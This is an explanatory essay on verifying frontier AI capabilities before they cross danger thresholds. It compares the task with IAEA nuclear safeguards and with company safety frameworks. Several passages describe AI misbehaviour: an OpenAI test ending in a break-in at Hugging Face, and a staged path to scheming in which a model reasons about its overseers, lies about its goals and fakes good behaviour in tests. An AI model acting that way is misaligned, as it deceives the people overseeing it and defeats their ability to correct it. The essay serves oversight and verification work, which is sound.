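# Verifying dangerous AI capabilities before they appear

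## What does it mean to verify a dangerous AI capability before it appears?

Verifying a dangerous AI capability before it appears means finding out how close an AI system is to an ability that would make serious harm feasible, without relying only on the developer's word. The field mostly concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, and takes much of its vocabulary from arms control. It focuses on capability thresholds, which are stated levels of ability at which a company's policy, a law or an agreement requires new action.

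Suppose a developer is halfway through training its next model and says the finished model will stay below a stated level of hacking ability. A regulator or a rival government wants to know whether that is true before training ends. The level could be the one OpenAI calls Critical. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help. A model also reaches it if, given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets.

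Nobody can directly check the developer's claim that the finished model will stay below the level, because that model does not exist yet. An outsider can check what the half-trained model does today and whether the developer keeps its promises about the rest of the work, such as how much more training it will run and how often it will stop to test. The outsider must then infer from those facts whether the claim is true, and the inference may be weak.

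OpenAI came close to this position in August 2026, though it raised the alarm itself. On 7 August it announced that, based on expert assessments and a few days of internal tests, it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra met the threshold, making it the first model the company had placed at that level. OpenAI released the model two days later with a *Safety overview* (2026). It gave the strongest hacking functions only to a small group of testers, a plan Fried (2026) had reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*. At each step, the public learned what OpenAI chose to announce.

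### How a frontier model is made, and when evidence appears

A frontier model begins with pre-training. The developer feeds a very large body of text, code and other data through a network of adjustable numbers, called model weights, and an algorithm gradually changes the weights until the network predicts the data well. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations).

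Compute provides the earliest evidence, because the developer must have chips, buildings and electricity in place before the training run starts. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) counts compute among the most promising things to verify. Frontier training requires it, it is easier to observe than data or algorithms, and one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. But the amount of compute is not specific evidence of hacking ability.

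Reinforcement learning follows pre-training. The model attempts tasks, such as repairing a broken program, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever scored well. Much of a model's skill at long, multi-step tasks with tools comes from this stage, so a hacking test run after pre-training alone may badly understate what the finished model can do. Small reinforcement-learning runs can give some advance notice of what large ones will produce. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run while it studied model behaviour in smaller ones.

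Developers save copies of a model's weights during training and can run dangerous-capability evaluations on any of them. These evaluations test whether the model can do something that would enable serious harm. To test for hacking ability, testers might put the model in a sealed-off network with a copy of a real system and see whether it can break in. The result depends partly on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out the model's best performance. They have to test behaviour because, as the UN Scientific Advisory Board notes, current techniques for reading a model's inner workings are too weak to verify anything reliably for another party.

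A model's abilities may rise after its initial training, with little additional training compute, if a developer trains it further on specialised data, connects it to better tools or lets it compute for longer on each problem. A test result can therefore be out of date within a couple of months.

Then staff use the model inside the company, often well before any customer sees it. This produces a new kind of evidence, a record of what the model does over long stretches of real work, which can contradict the test results. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks exposed new kinds of failure that the company's existing pre-deployment evaluations had missed. The company paused access, and Tarre's *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (2026) reports that it later restored access with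 restrictions.

Outsiders can't test a model without the developer's permission until release, the last stage. Pistillo and Stix (2024), in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, found that information about capabilities tends to arrive late, often only at release. Sometimes it arrives even later. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and published its safety document in August, nearly three months later. The regulator in the example wants an answer at least three stages before release.

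### Monitoring, verification and proof

Monitoring is collecting information about an activity over time. Verification is checking whether a party's declarations are true or its promises kept. In *Witness for the Prosecution*, an essay on arms control treaties, Ifft distinguishes gathering data, which is monitoring, from deciding at the political level whether a party is keeping its obligation, which is verification. An official who logs a data centre's electricity use is monitoring it. If she compares the log with the training run the developer declared and concludes that the declaration is true, she has verified the declaration.

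*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into showing that declared uses of large-scale computing comply with the rules and showing that there are no undeclared ones. In the hacking example, the developer could hand over an honest record of one model while training a stronger one elsewhere, so checking that record would not verify everything.

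Before a model reaches a threshold, most of the evidence a verifier can gather consists of indicators, observable things that tend to accompany an approaching capability, such as a large training run or a rising score on a hacking test. Testing can sometimes provide direct proof of an ability. Fried reported that Astra discovered two unknown vulnerabilities during testing and chained them together, which showed that it had part of the ability in question. But testing can't prove in the same way that a model lacks an ability, since a failed test may reflect a poor test. Ifft describes the same problem in arms control, where inspectors may have gone to the wrong site, or to the right one on the wrong day. He adds that anyone who takes this point to extremes will never settle a question of compliance. In practice, the parties have to agree on how much confidence is enough.

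Obeying a rule also does not guarantee safety. A verifier might establish beyond doubt that a developer used fewer than a certain number of operations, or that its model scored below a certain mark. Baker and colleagues point out that someone must still show, by separate analysis, that those limits address the danger they were meant for.

Capability also differs from the intention to use it. Ifft complains about loose talk of countries with the "capability" to make biological weapons, a description that fits any country with a developed pharmaceutical industry. Similarly, a model that finds software flaws for attackers can also find them for the people who fix them, so a developer may approach the threshold openly and for defensible reasons. But evidence of good intentions is a poor substitute for evidence about capability. Weeks before the Astra announcement, an OpenAI test had ended in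 a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone there wanted it. Verification before a threshold therefore has to focus on what a system can do or soon will be able to do, and treat motives as a separate question.

### Who does the checking

The company sees the evidence first, because it has the weights, the training records and the staff who know where the model is strong. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. However good this process is, an outsider who relies on it is taking the company's word, so it is not yet verification by the definition above. But it produces most of the evidence that other verifiers would want to check.

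An outside evaluator, typically a specialist organisation that tests models, is independent of the developer but needs its invitation to test a model. In its August announcement, OpenAI promised to work with government agencies and selected AI safety organisations to test Astra. The company decides whom to select, when they start and what they can access. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, name three difficulties in evaluating somebody else's model: making sure it is the right model, keeping the process secure for both sides, and having tests that work. The first is easy to underrate. If a company hands over an older or weaker version, even an honest evaluator will produce a reassuring report about the wrong model.

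A regulator can compel disclosure, but the law usually requires only a report that the developer writes. Pistillo and Stix explain that the EU's AI Act requires a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks once a model has "high impact capabilities", or once it becomes known that the model will have them. In principle, this allows for early warning, but it depends on knowledge that the developer is best placed to have, or to avoid having. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) mentions non-public reports to regulators under laws in California and New York and under the EU's code of practice, but still finds that policymakers lack visibility into how companies use their models internally. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says plainly that self-reporting does not replace outside verification.

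Another state has the least access and the most reason for suspicion. It can inspect only what an agreement allows or what its intelligence services can find, and Scher and Thiergart assume that its opponent can use a government's resources to cheat. Testing the rival's public products would not help much. Baker and colleagues observe that this misses every model the rival keeps private, and that a dishonest developer might recognise the tests and fake the answers. The inspected state has reason for suspicion too, since an inspector who can confirm what a data centre is doing may also steal its secrets.

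A rival state also has to reach its own conclusion. Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, describe treaties with no independent body to rule on disputes, in which each government weighed the data for itself. They write that compliance findings are almost always a matter of judgment and sometimes rest on political considerations. Rivals would probably have to judge compliance with an AI agreement in the same way, using less definitive data.

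### False alarms, missed warnings and warning time

A verifier can raise a false alarm about a model that won't cross the threshold, or miss one that will. Reducing one error with the same evidence generally increases the other. In a hypothetical set of 200 training runs, 10 will cross the threshold, and an indicator flags 90% of those 10 but also 10% of the other 190. It raises 28 alarms, 19 of them false, and misses one dangerous run. When few runs are dangerous, even a fairly good indicator produces mostly false alarms. A stricter cut-off would reduce the false alarms but probably miss more dangerous runs.

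A false alarm can stop useful work, and repeated false alarms can teach people to ignore later warnings, while a missed warning leaves everyone unprepared for a model that already exists. Ifft recalls Cold War enthusiasts who mistook earthquakes for nuclear explosions, and describes the opposite failing in later years, a reluctance to face inconvenient violations. A shortage of data was not the only cause of either failing.

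Some developers deal with the problem by assuming the worst. *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk* (Coulton, 2025) reports that by December 2025 the company was already treating new models as potentially high-risk. The August phrase "cannot rule out" also makes doubt enough to trigger precautions. This approach guards well against missed warnings, as long as whoever applies it is willing to accept false alarms.

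A correct signal can still come too late. Warning time, the interval between a usable signal and the arrival of the dangerous capability, has to be long enough for somebody to confirm the signal, decide on a response and carry it out. US and Soviet negotiators built their treaties around a similar aim, which Podvig and Woolf describe as detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset the risk.

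By this measure, the public may have had almost no warning about Astra. There were 27 days between the first announcement and the release, but the September finding rested on further evidence and evaluations, and the model may well have already had the ability on 7 August. This is not certain, because some Astra training continued in between. If the ability was there from the start, the 27 days were notice of a product launch, not of the capability itself. The company had hardly more notice than the public, since by its own account it reached its conclusion only the night before it told them.

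### Why check before the threshold, and why it is harder

Most existing checks happen around release. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes release as the decision that risk evaluations inform, with options such as gradual or restricted access. Checking at release would be late for a model with Critical hacking ability, because once its weights exist, a thief can copy them, and the developer's own staff can run the model at scale for months without releasing anything. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) found that governance of this internal use appeared to be absent. The *Preparedness Framework* partly recognises the problem by requiring safeguards during development for any model that reaches the Critical level, regardless of release plans.

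There is also a practical argument for acting early. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, holds that outsiders can verify whether someone is creating a new AI much more easily than they can verify that nobody is using an existing one dangerously. Creating a frontier model uses thousands of chips for months. Running one for a harmful purpose may take far fewer, and Baker and colleagues concede that small-scale use could fall within the margin of error of some monitoring equipment.

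However, a finished model is easier to test because it doesn't change, so two teams can run the same test on it and compare results. A model in training changes from week to week. If it fails a hacking test today, the verifier learns little about what the next round of reinforcement learning will add, and the developer may not know either. Tests are immature even for finished models, as Scher and Thiergart stress, so checking early means forecasting capabilities that evaluators can't yet measure reliably.

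The verifier must therefore look for things that come before the capability, such as the computing power used to develop it or precursory capabilities. These are lesser skills without which the dangerous capability would be impossible. Nuclear inspectors also have to warn of a weapon before it exists, but they have the advantage that they can measure the material every bomb needs.

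## How do nuclear inspectors raise the alarm before a bomb exists?

A state cannot build a nuclear bomb without plutonium or highly enriched uranium, however good its physicists are, and neither material can be mined. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that bombs use, so an enrichment plant has to raise that share, usually by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. Plutonium occurs in nature only in traces. Reactors produce it in their fuel, and a reprocessing plant then has to separate it chemically from the rest of the highly radioactive fuel. Both routes need specialised plants and produce material that inspectors can weigh, sample and count.

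The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a Vienna body linked to the United Nations, builds its inspections around nuclear material. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, members other than the five recognised nuclear powers promise not to make nuclear weapons. They also accept IAEA safeguards, which means they declare their nuclear material and let inspectors check the declaration. The inspectors' task is to detect, in good time, the diversion of "significant quantities" of material from peaceful use. A state could still be some way from a bomb when they find that material is missing.

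The agency's standard agreement did not say how much nuclear material was significant or how quickly its diversion had to be detected to be timely. A group of technical advisers worked on the question for several years and in 1977 proposed figures as provisional guidelines for planning inspections (Cochran, 2005, *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*). The agency has used such figures ever since.

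### How much material, and how fast

A significant quantity is the approximate amount of nuclear material that could be enough to make a bomb. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) sets it at 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235), or 75 kg of uranium-235 in uranium below 20%, which needs more enrichment first. The figures allow for material lost in processing and machining.

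A bomb can be made with less nuclear material than the IAEA's "significant quantity", though people often quote that figure as a minimum, as Moore (2025) complains in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure. Cochran would divide the IAEA's figures for both plutonium and highly enriched uranium by about eight. By the estimates he cites, even a country with modest skills could make a small bomb from 3 kg of plutonium. Moore explains that the IAEA hasn't lowered its plutonium figure because halving it would require inspections about twice as often, and the agency is chronically short of money. The amount that triggers an alarm therefore depends partly on the agency's budget.

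The second figure is the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn nuclear material into finished metal parts for a bomb. It depends on the starting material, and it largely determines the third figure, the timeliness goal, which is how soon after a diversion inspectors aim to detect it.

| Starting material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | one month |
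| The same, as oxides or other fresh compounds | 1–3 weeks | one month |
| The same, inside used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | three months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium, thorium | 3–12 months | one year |

The conversion times come from the 2022 glossary, and the goals from an earlier edition that Cochran quotes. The agency connects them by assuming the worst case, in which the state has already built every workshop it needs, rehearsed with dummy material, and assembled and tested the rest of the bomb, and lacks only the nuclear material. The conversion time is then nearly all the warning time there is, so inspectors must check at intervals of about the same length. In three of the four rows, the goal is at or just above the upper end of the conversion range.

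In the first row, the inspections are too far apart. If a state can shape metal into bomb parts in 7 to 10 days, an inspector who comes once a month may arrive three weeks late. Cochran finds this puzzling, and he estimates that Los Alamos made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. He also thinks that even a month is too short to be useful, because the agency's staff could not write their report and get it through the agency's board to the UN Security Council in that time, let alone leave time for diplomacy. A state that still had to build its workshops would take longer than the table suggests, so inspectors may often have more warning, but they cannot count on it.

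### Material accountancy in a working plant

Inspectors detect missing material in much the same way as an auditor detects missing money. For each plant, or part of one, and for each period, they work out:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

A hypothetical reprocessing plant starts the year with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg in used fuel, ships 7,950 kg and ends with 240 kg. That leaves 10 kg unaccounted for, which is more than a significant quantity.

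In a store of whole fuel assemblies, any discrepancy would point to a mistake or diversion, because workers can count the assemblies. In a reprocessing plant, plutonium moves through tanks and pipes as liquid and powder, and every measurement is slightly off, so nobody expects the accounts to balance exactly. The IAEA's glossary gives an expected uncertainty of 1% for plants of this type. On 8,000 kg of plutonium, that is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, so the missing 10 kg is well within the expected uncertainty.

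The 80 kg is a standard deviation, a measure of how far results scatter, and inspectors normally treat a difference as a warning only at two or three times that amount. With the limit at 160 kg, a plant with no plutonium missing has about a 2.3% chance of exceeding it through measurement error alone. If the operator secretly removes 8 kg over the year, enough for a bomb, the chance rises only to about 2.9%. It reaches 50% only if the operator takes 160 kg, or twenty significant quantities.

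Cochran describes commercial plants that process around 800 tonnes of used fuel a year, about 1% of which is plutonium. He estimates that a state with a large declared plant could divert a significant quantity of plutonium in about a month without detection.

Closing the books more often helps detect a sudden theft. The same plant would handle about 667 kg in one month. If the uncertainty stayed at 1%, it would be under 7 kg, so a loss of 8 kg in that month would at least look odd. More frequent accounting helps much less against a thief who takes two-thirds of a kilogram every month. Repeated measurements also don't remove a systematic error, because a scale that reads slightly high in January will probably read slightly high in June.

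### Seals, cameras and surprise visits

Because arithmetic alone cannot show whether material is missing from a large plant, inspectors also watch the material itself. They put tamper-evident seals on containers and doors. Some seals have a fibre-optic loop around the lid and log every opening. Cameras cover the storage halls, and radiation detectors at the gateways register nuclear material passing through. These devices preserve what inspectors call continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where the material is and what has happened to it. An inspector who measured a container in March and finds its seal intact in June does not have to measure it again. A broken seal does not by itself prove that anyone took material, since a forklift may have knocked it off, so inspectors open the container and measure the contents again.

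Inspectors can't measure everything, so they draw samples. The number of containers they must check is roughly

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

where N is the number of containers, β is the chance of missing a theft that the inspectors are willing to accept, and D is the number of containers the thief has tampered with. Suppose a store holds 200 containers with 2 kg of plutonium each, and inspectors want a 90% chance of catching the loss of 8 kg. A thief who empties four containers leaves few traces to find, and the inspectors must check 88 of the 200. If he takes 200 grams from each of 40 containers, a sample of 12 is enough, but the measurements must be good enough to notice that a tenth of the contents has gone. Inspectors therefore combine quick, rough checks on many containers with slow, precise ones on a few.

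Inspectors also have to guard against borrowing, in which one plant lends material to another for an inspection so that the same plutonium is counted twice. They can defeat this by visiting both plants at once or by making random visits at short notice. For routine visits to plants with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, the agency usually gives at least 24 hours' notice, and it may make some visits without notice.

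### Iraq and the search for undeclared sites

These checks start from what the state has declared, so they can miss undeclared work, as they did in Iraq. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes how Iraq came close to a bomb while under IAEA inspection, partly by working in buildings next to those that inspectors visited. The outside world learned how far the programme had got only in 1991, after a US-led coalition defeated Iraq in the Gulf War.

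The standard agreements of the 1970s gave inspectors very little power to look for secret sites, so carelessness was not the problem. Baker collects the usual explanations for this limit but warns that the evidence for them is thin. Negotiators expected intelligence agencies to find secret plants and report them, and they doubted that most countries could build a complete production chain alone. They also thought that states would never accept inspectors who could go anywhere, and that the agency lacked good methods for finding hidden plants. Iraq disproved the assumption that intelligence agencies would find secret plants.

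The agency first used powers it already had but had not been using, such as demanding the designs of new plants earlier and taking environmental samples. To take a sample, an inspector wipes a surface with ultra-clean cotton, and a laboratory measures the mix of isotopes in single particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across. Enrichment plants can hardly avoid releasing such particles. If the operator declares uranium enriched to 4% and a particle turns out to be enriched to 60%, the operator has to explain the discrepancy. To avoid false alarms, the samplers first wipe their own hands and clothes, in case they have carried in dust from the last plant.

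Cochran quotes the nuclear specialist Marvin Miller, who thought swabbing had dramatically improved the agency's ability to catch a declared plant making bomb-grade uranium. Secret plants are harder to detect. Miller described a centrifuge plant that could make 25 kg a year of uranium enriched to 90% in about 500 square metres, using less than 100 kilowatts of power and releasing very little into the air. Inspectors can confirm a suspicion about such a building, but someone first has to tell them where to look.

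New legal powers took longer. In 1993 the agency began a reform programme to check whether declarations were complete as well as correct, and in 1997 it adopted the Model Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplementary agreement. A state that accepts it must also report its uranium mines, nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, and factories that make parts such as centrifuges. Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice and, with some restrictions, ask to take samples anywhere else in the country. Reporting duties help even when a state ignores them, because it is much harder to give an innocent explanation for a secret centrifuge factory that the state was legally required to declare.

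The agency also began to look at each country as a whole. It lists the plausible technical routes by which the country could obtain one significant quantity of bomb-ready metal, a method it calls acquisition path analysis. One route might start with the theft of declared used fuel, continue with secret reprocessing at a declared plant, and finish with conversion to metal at a hidden site. Inspectors then concentrate on the steps that matter most. In a country without a reprocessing plant, they can spend less time on the plutonium locked in used fuel and more on uranium enrichment. They do this analysis without judging whether the government wants a bomb.

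Even with these powers, the agency depends on others to tell it where to look. Baker counts four states where it investigated what proved to be undeclared plants. Three of those investigations began mainly or entirely because of tips from intelligence agencies, and none began mainly because of the agency's own routine work. He concludes that the agency has no procedures for hidden plants as thorough as those it uses at declared ones.

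### Safeguards and arms control

IAEA safeguards are one of two main kinds of nuclear verification, which people often conflate when they apply nuclear history to AI. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) calls safeguards intra-state verification, in which an international agency establishes that a country's civilian nuclear programme really is civilian. In inter-state verification, governments that have agreed to limit their weapons or tests check each other's compliance. Their methods range from very intrusive inspections, as under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, to a worldwide network of sensors that detects nuclear explosions.

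Only safeguards are meant to give warning before a country builds its first bomb. Under the US-Russian missile treaties, inspectors visited declared bases, up to a yearly quota, to count existing weapons. Both countries relied on satellites and other intelligence to look for hidden ones. Seismic stations detect a bomb only after it explodes.

The two kinds of verification also differ in who judges compliance. The IAEA's board can refer a state to the Security Council, whereas the parties to an arms control treaty generally decide for themselves whether the other side has cheated. Panda and McKeon argue that politics has obstructed good verification more than technology has in both cases.

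### The track record

Baker reviewed how often each system had missed a serious violation. As far as the public knows, no state has acquired nuclear weapons while it belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, although seven members tried. North Korea, one of the seven, announced its withdrawal several years before it had a bomb. In about fifty years, no state is known to have tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a plant under full safeguards. The three arms control treaties with extensive inspections have led to only one allegation of serious hidden cheating, when the United States accused Russia of secretly developing a banned missile. The test-ban sensors detected all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests.

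The failures happened under the standard safeguards agreement, an older and weaker arrangement. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret plants while bound by it, and inspectors did not notice. Inspectors did better in North Korea, where their first visits showed that the country had separated more plutonium than it admitted. That warning came in time, but diplomacy still failed to prevent North Korea from building a bomb.

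Baker writes that the strongest system of each kind has had no known major failure, but he acknowledges that the record is thin. The Additional Protocol has hardly been tested, because Iran is the only state known to have pursued weapons-related work while applying it. Inspectors asked for access to three suspected sites there, took samples and found man-made uranium particles at all three, but Iran's limited cooperation kept them from learning the details. The record would also not include a perfectly hidden programme. And if no state has tried to steal from a safeguarded plant, inspections may have deterred it, or building a secret plant may have looked easier.

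The agency does not always determine whether a state has undeclared nuclear activity. For 2021, it was still evaluating this for 60 of the 132 states that had both a standard agreement and an Additional Protocol.

### Iran, June 2025 to November 2026

Until June 2025 the IAEA inspected Iranian nuclear sites almost daily. By its figures, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% that month. If all of it was at 60%, it contained 264.5 kg of uranium-235, or 10.6 "significant quantities" of 25 kg each. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, gave a similar figure of "as many as 10" bombs in an interview, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* (2025). He added that this did not mean Iran had a bomb. To build one, Iran would normally enrich the uranium further, to about 90%, and would then have to make the metal parts and the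 rest of the weapon.

On 12 June 2025 Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but the visit did not happen because Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that day. The United States later joined the bombing. Inspectors have never seen the plant. CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* quotes the agency as saying that it does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds any nuclear material.

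Since the attacks, Iran has kept inspectors out of all the bombed sites. It allowed some visits to undamaged sites in 2025, but a second war began on 28 February 2026, and since that month inspectors have carried out checks only at the Bushehr power station. Highly enriched uranium that has not been in a reactor falls under the one-month goal, but by mid-November 2026 the agency had not verified Iran's stock for 17 months. It had already called the check "long overdue" in a report around June, according to Financial Express' *Where is Iran's enriched uranium?*

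On 13 November 2026 Grossi reported that the agency had lost continuity of knowledge over the highly enriched uranium more than a year earlier. According to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, inspectors could not say where the 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium was or what condition it was in, and had also lost track of 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium. The agency was therefore "not able to conclude" that Iran had diverted no declared material.

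The agency's lack of any measurement is not evidence of diversion, because it would have none whether the uranium was still in the tunnels at Isfahan or had been trucked out the week after the bombing. A measured shortfall would be evidence, as would a particle of 90% uranium on a workshop wall. Grossi said in March that he believed a significant amount of the uranium was in the tunnels. Iran's refusal to admit inspectors does not settle the question either. A government hiding a diversion would keep them out, but so might one that feared their findings would guide the next air strike.

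Baker explains that the agency can still report a state without proof of diversion if it cannot verify that the state is complying, although in practice it usually waits for clearer signs of a violation. In September 2026 its board referred Iran to the Security Council for failing to meet its reporting obligations, the first such referral in 20 years, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. The rule makes sense because any state could otherwise avoid an accusation by keeping inspectors out. But it also means that a theft, a war or a political quarrel can lead to the same alarm.

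The deadlock continued at the board's November meeting. Grossi told reporters on the 18th that the agency could not say where the material was or what had happened to it, according to ABC Color's *El OIEA pide a Irán cooperación para poder verificar si su programa nuclear es pacífico* (2026). The next day the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", as Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*. Iran, Russia and China had already said that full inspections could resume only when the attacks and threats stopped and Iran had credible guarantees against new ones, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*.

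If inspectors get back in, they will have to find the uranium and measure it again, because new seals and cameras can't show what happened to it while they were away. A total close to 440.9 kg would settle most of the doubt about that stock. If they find less, they will have to work out how much of the rest is under the rubble and how much somebody took away.

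## How is the stage before a dangerous capability defined?

Before anyone can verify that an AI developer is still at a safe distance from a dangerous capability, someone has to decide which skills or test scores count as close. A model close to a dangerous capability contains no substance that inspectors could measure, whereas if Iran let nuclear inspectors back into its tunnels, they could check how much uranium it has and how far it has enriched it.

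Some proposals define this stage by listing the lesser skills that a dangerous capability depends on. Others set a point below the capability threshold on the same scale, or define the stage by how close a model would bring a particular person to causing a particular harm.

### Precursory capabilities and zones

Pistillo and Stix of Apollo Research, which tests AI models, proposed their scheme in December 2024. They define a precursory capability by a "but for" test, under which a skill qualifies if the dangerous action would be impossible without it. In their example, a thief who wants to empty a vault needs to be able to pick locks, which takes skill with tools and some knowledge of how locks work. Before that, he has to be able to see or feel the vault and hold the tools. The idea comes from event trees, the diagrams that nuclear engineers use to trace how an accident at a power station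 could unfold.

Pistillo and Stix then arrange the precursors in zones that lead from basic skills to a red line, a level of risk that is unacceptable without adequate safeguards. Their example is scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. In the first zone, the model can reason about itself and achieve goals. Further along, it can reason that people have power over it, and later that it is less likely to succeed if they discover its goals. Near the red line, it can lie about its goals and fake good behaviour in tests even under strong oversight. The order is meant to be causal, since a model can't see a need to undermine its overseers unless it understands that they can affect it. They offer the list only as an illustration, and say that a fuller version would be a network showing which skills lead to which.

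Under this rule, a developer reports a precursor as soon as its own tests find one, without waiting for release. The report goes to a government AI safety institute, which protects it more strictly the closer the precursor's zone is to the red line, and classifies it if necessary. Institutes would also share the information with their counterparts abroad. The EU's two-week deadline does not cover precursors.

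The "but for" test is much better for ruling out a danger than for confirming one. If an attack really requires a certain skill, a model without that skill can't carry out the attack. But a model with the skill may still lack several others, so finding one precursor only shows that the model has some of what the attack requires.

### Buffers and alert thresholds

Companies mostly use a safety buffer, a gap between the level at which they start to act and the level they fear. In a hypothetical case, a dangerous level of hacking ability corresponds to 80 points on a test, and scores are rising by 4 points a month. The developer tests every three months and needs two more months to put safeguards in place. The alert threshold can then be no higher than

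80 − 4 × (3 + 2) = 60 points.

If progress doubles to 8 points a month, the alert threshold has to drop to 40, or the developer has to test more often or prepare faster. The IAEA ties its inspection intervals to conversion times for much the same reason.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) show how this works in practice. OpenAI plans to replace its framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. In a separate post, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promised to publish its findings with each frontier release.

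| Company | What prompts early action | When it tests or reports | Who is told |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A model reaches High, the level below Critical | Tests during development and before deployment | Internal advisory group and management; the public at each frontier release |
| Google DeepMind | A model crosses an alert threshold just below a critical level | Full assessment before a new frontier model's first outside release; lighter checks after further training | Internal reviewers; governments only in some cases at the critical level itself |
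| Anthropic | An internal model may pose certain risks well above those the company has publicly analysed | Risk report every 3–6 months; separate analysis within 30 days of finding such a model | Board, oversight trust and at least 200 staff in full; the public with redactions |

Google DeepMind comes closest to the calculation above. It designs its alert thresholds to flag a model that might reach a critical level before the next full assessment, and says it may lower them or test more often if progress speeds up. When a model crosses an alert threshold, the company assesses it more closely and prepares a response plan. The plan is usually to apply safeguards, but if the model still seems far from the critical level, it may be to move the alert threshold. The company does not promise to tell a government at this stage. It aims to share information only once a model has reached a critical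 level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety".

In April, Google DeepMind also introduced Tracked Capability Levels, which mark abilities that could cause significant but not severe harm. They are different from alert thresholds. One covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and another a model's ability to understand its situation and get around basic oversight. Hacking has a critical level but no tracked level.

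Anthropic's 2023 policy called for a buffer of a sixfold margin in effective compute, which counts better training methods as well as more computation. For example, three times the computation with methods three times as efficient makes a ninefold increase. In October 2024, the company replaced the fixed figure with a requirement to argue that a model was "sufficiently far" from each threshold. In its log of changes, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold margin, and that it could not predict a buffer with confidence using its techniques. It relied instead on observation and rough predictions, which it considered tolerable while capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale.

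Anthropic's July 2026 policy has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily, and one for automated research. None covers hacking, and none has a separate alert threshold, although Anthropic says earlier or more easily measured thresholds might make sense for automated research. The 30-day rule applies only to internal models that raise the risk of sabotage or automated research. That increase is measured against earlier models the company has written about, so a model can trigger the rule when it is far from a threshold or very close to one. The 30 days begin only when Anthropic has reached a decision about the model.

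Crossing a threshold now has less definite consequences at Anthropic, too. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company originally committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Since February 2026, it has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot promise to follow alone.

In hacking, a model reaches OpenAI's High level if it can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. OpenAI requires safeguards against that danger itself, but High is also a stage before Critical, where the company's framework requires it to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. For AI that improves itself, the framework explicitly treats High as an earlier milestone, by which OpenAI should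 have made significant progress on the precautions it will need at Critical.

OpenAI's framework has no level for hacking capability between High and Critical, but the company acted on its Astra model when it could no longer rule out Critical. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI paused any work on the model that did not meet tighter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and stronger protection of the weights.

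A trigger worded as "cannot rule out" is hard to verify. An inspector can check whether a model scores above 60 on a test by running the test again. But to check whether a company could still rule out a capability, the inspector has to repeat the company's whole judgement, and two competent teams with the same evidence may disagree. A careless company may also rule out capabilities that a careful one would not.

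### Pre-hazard thresholds for developers behind the frontier

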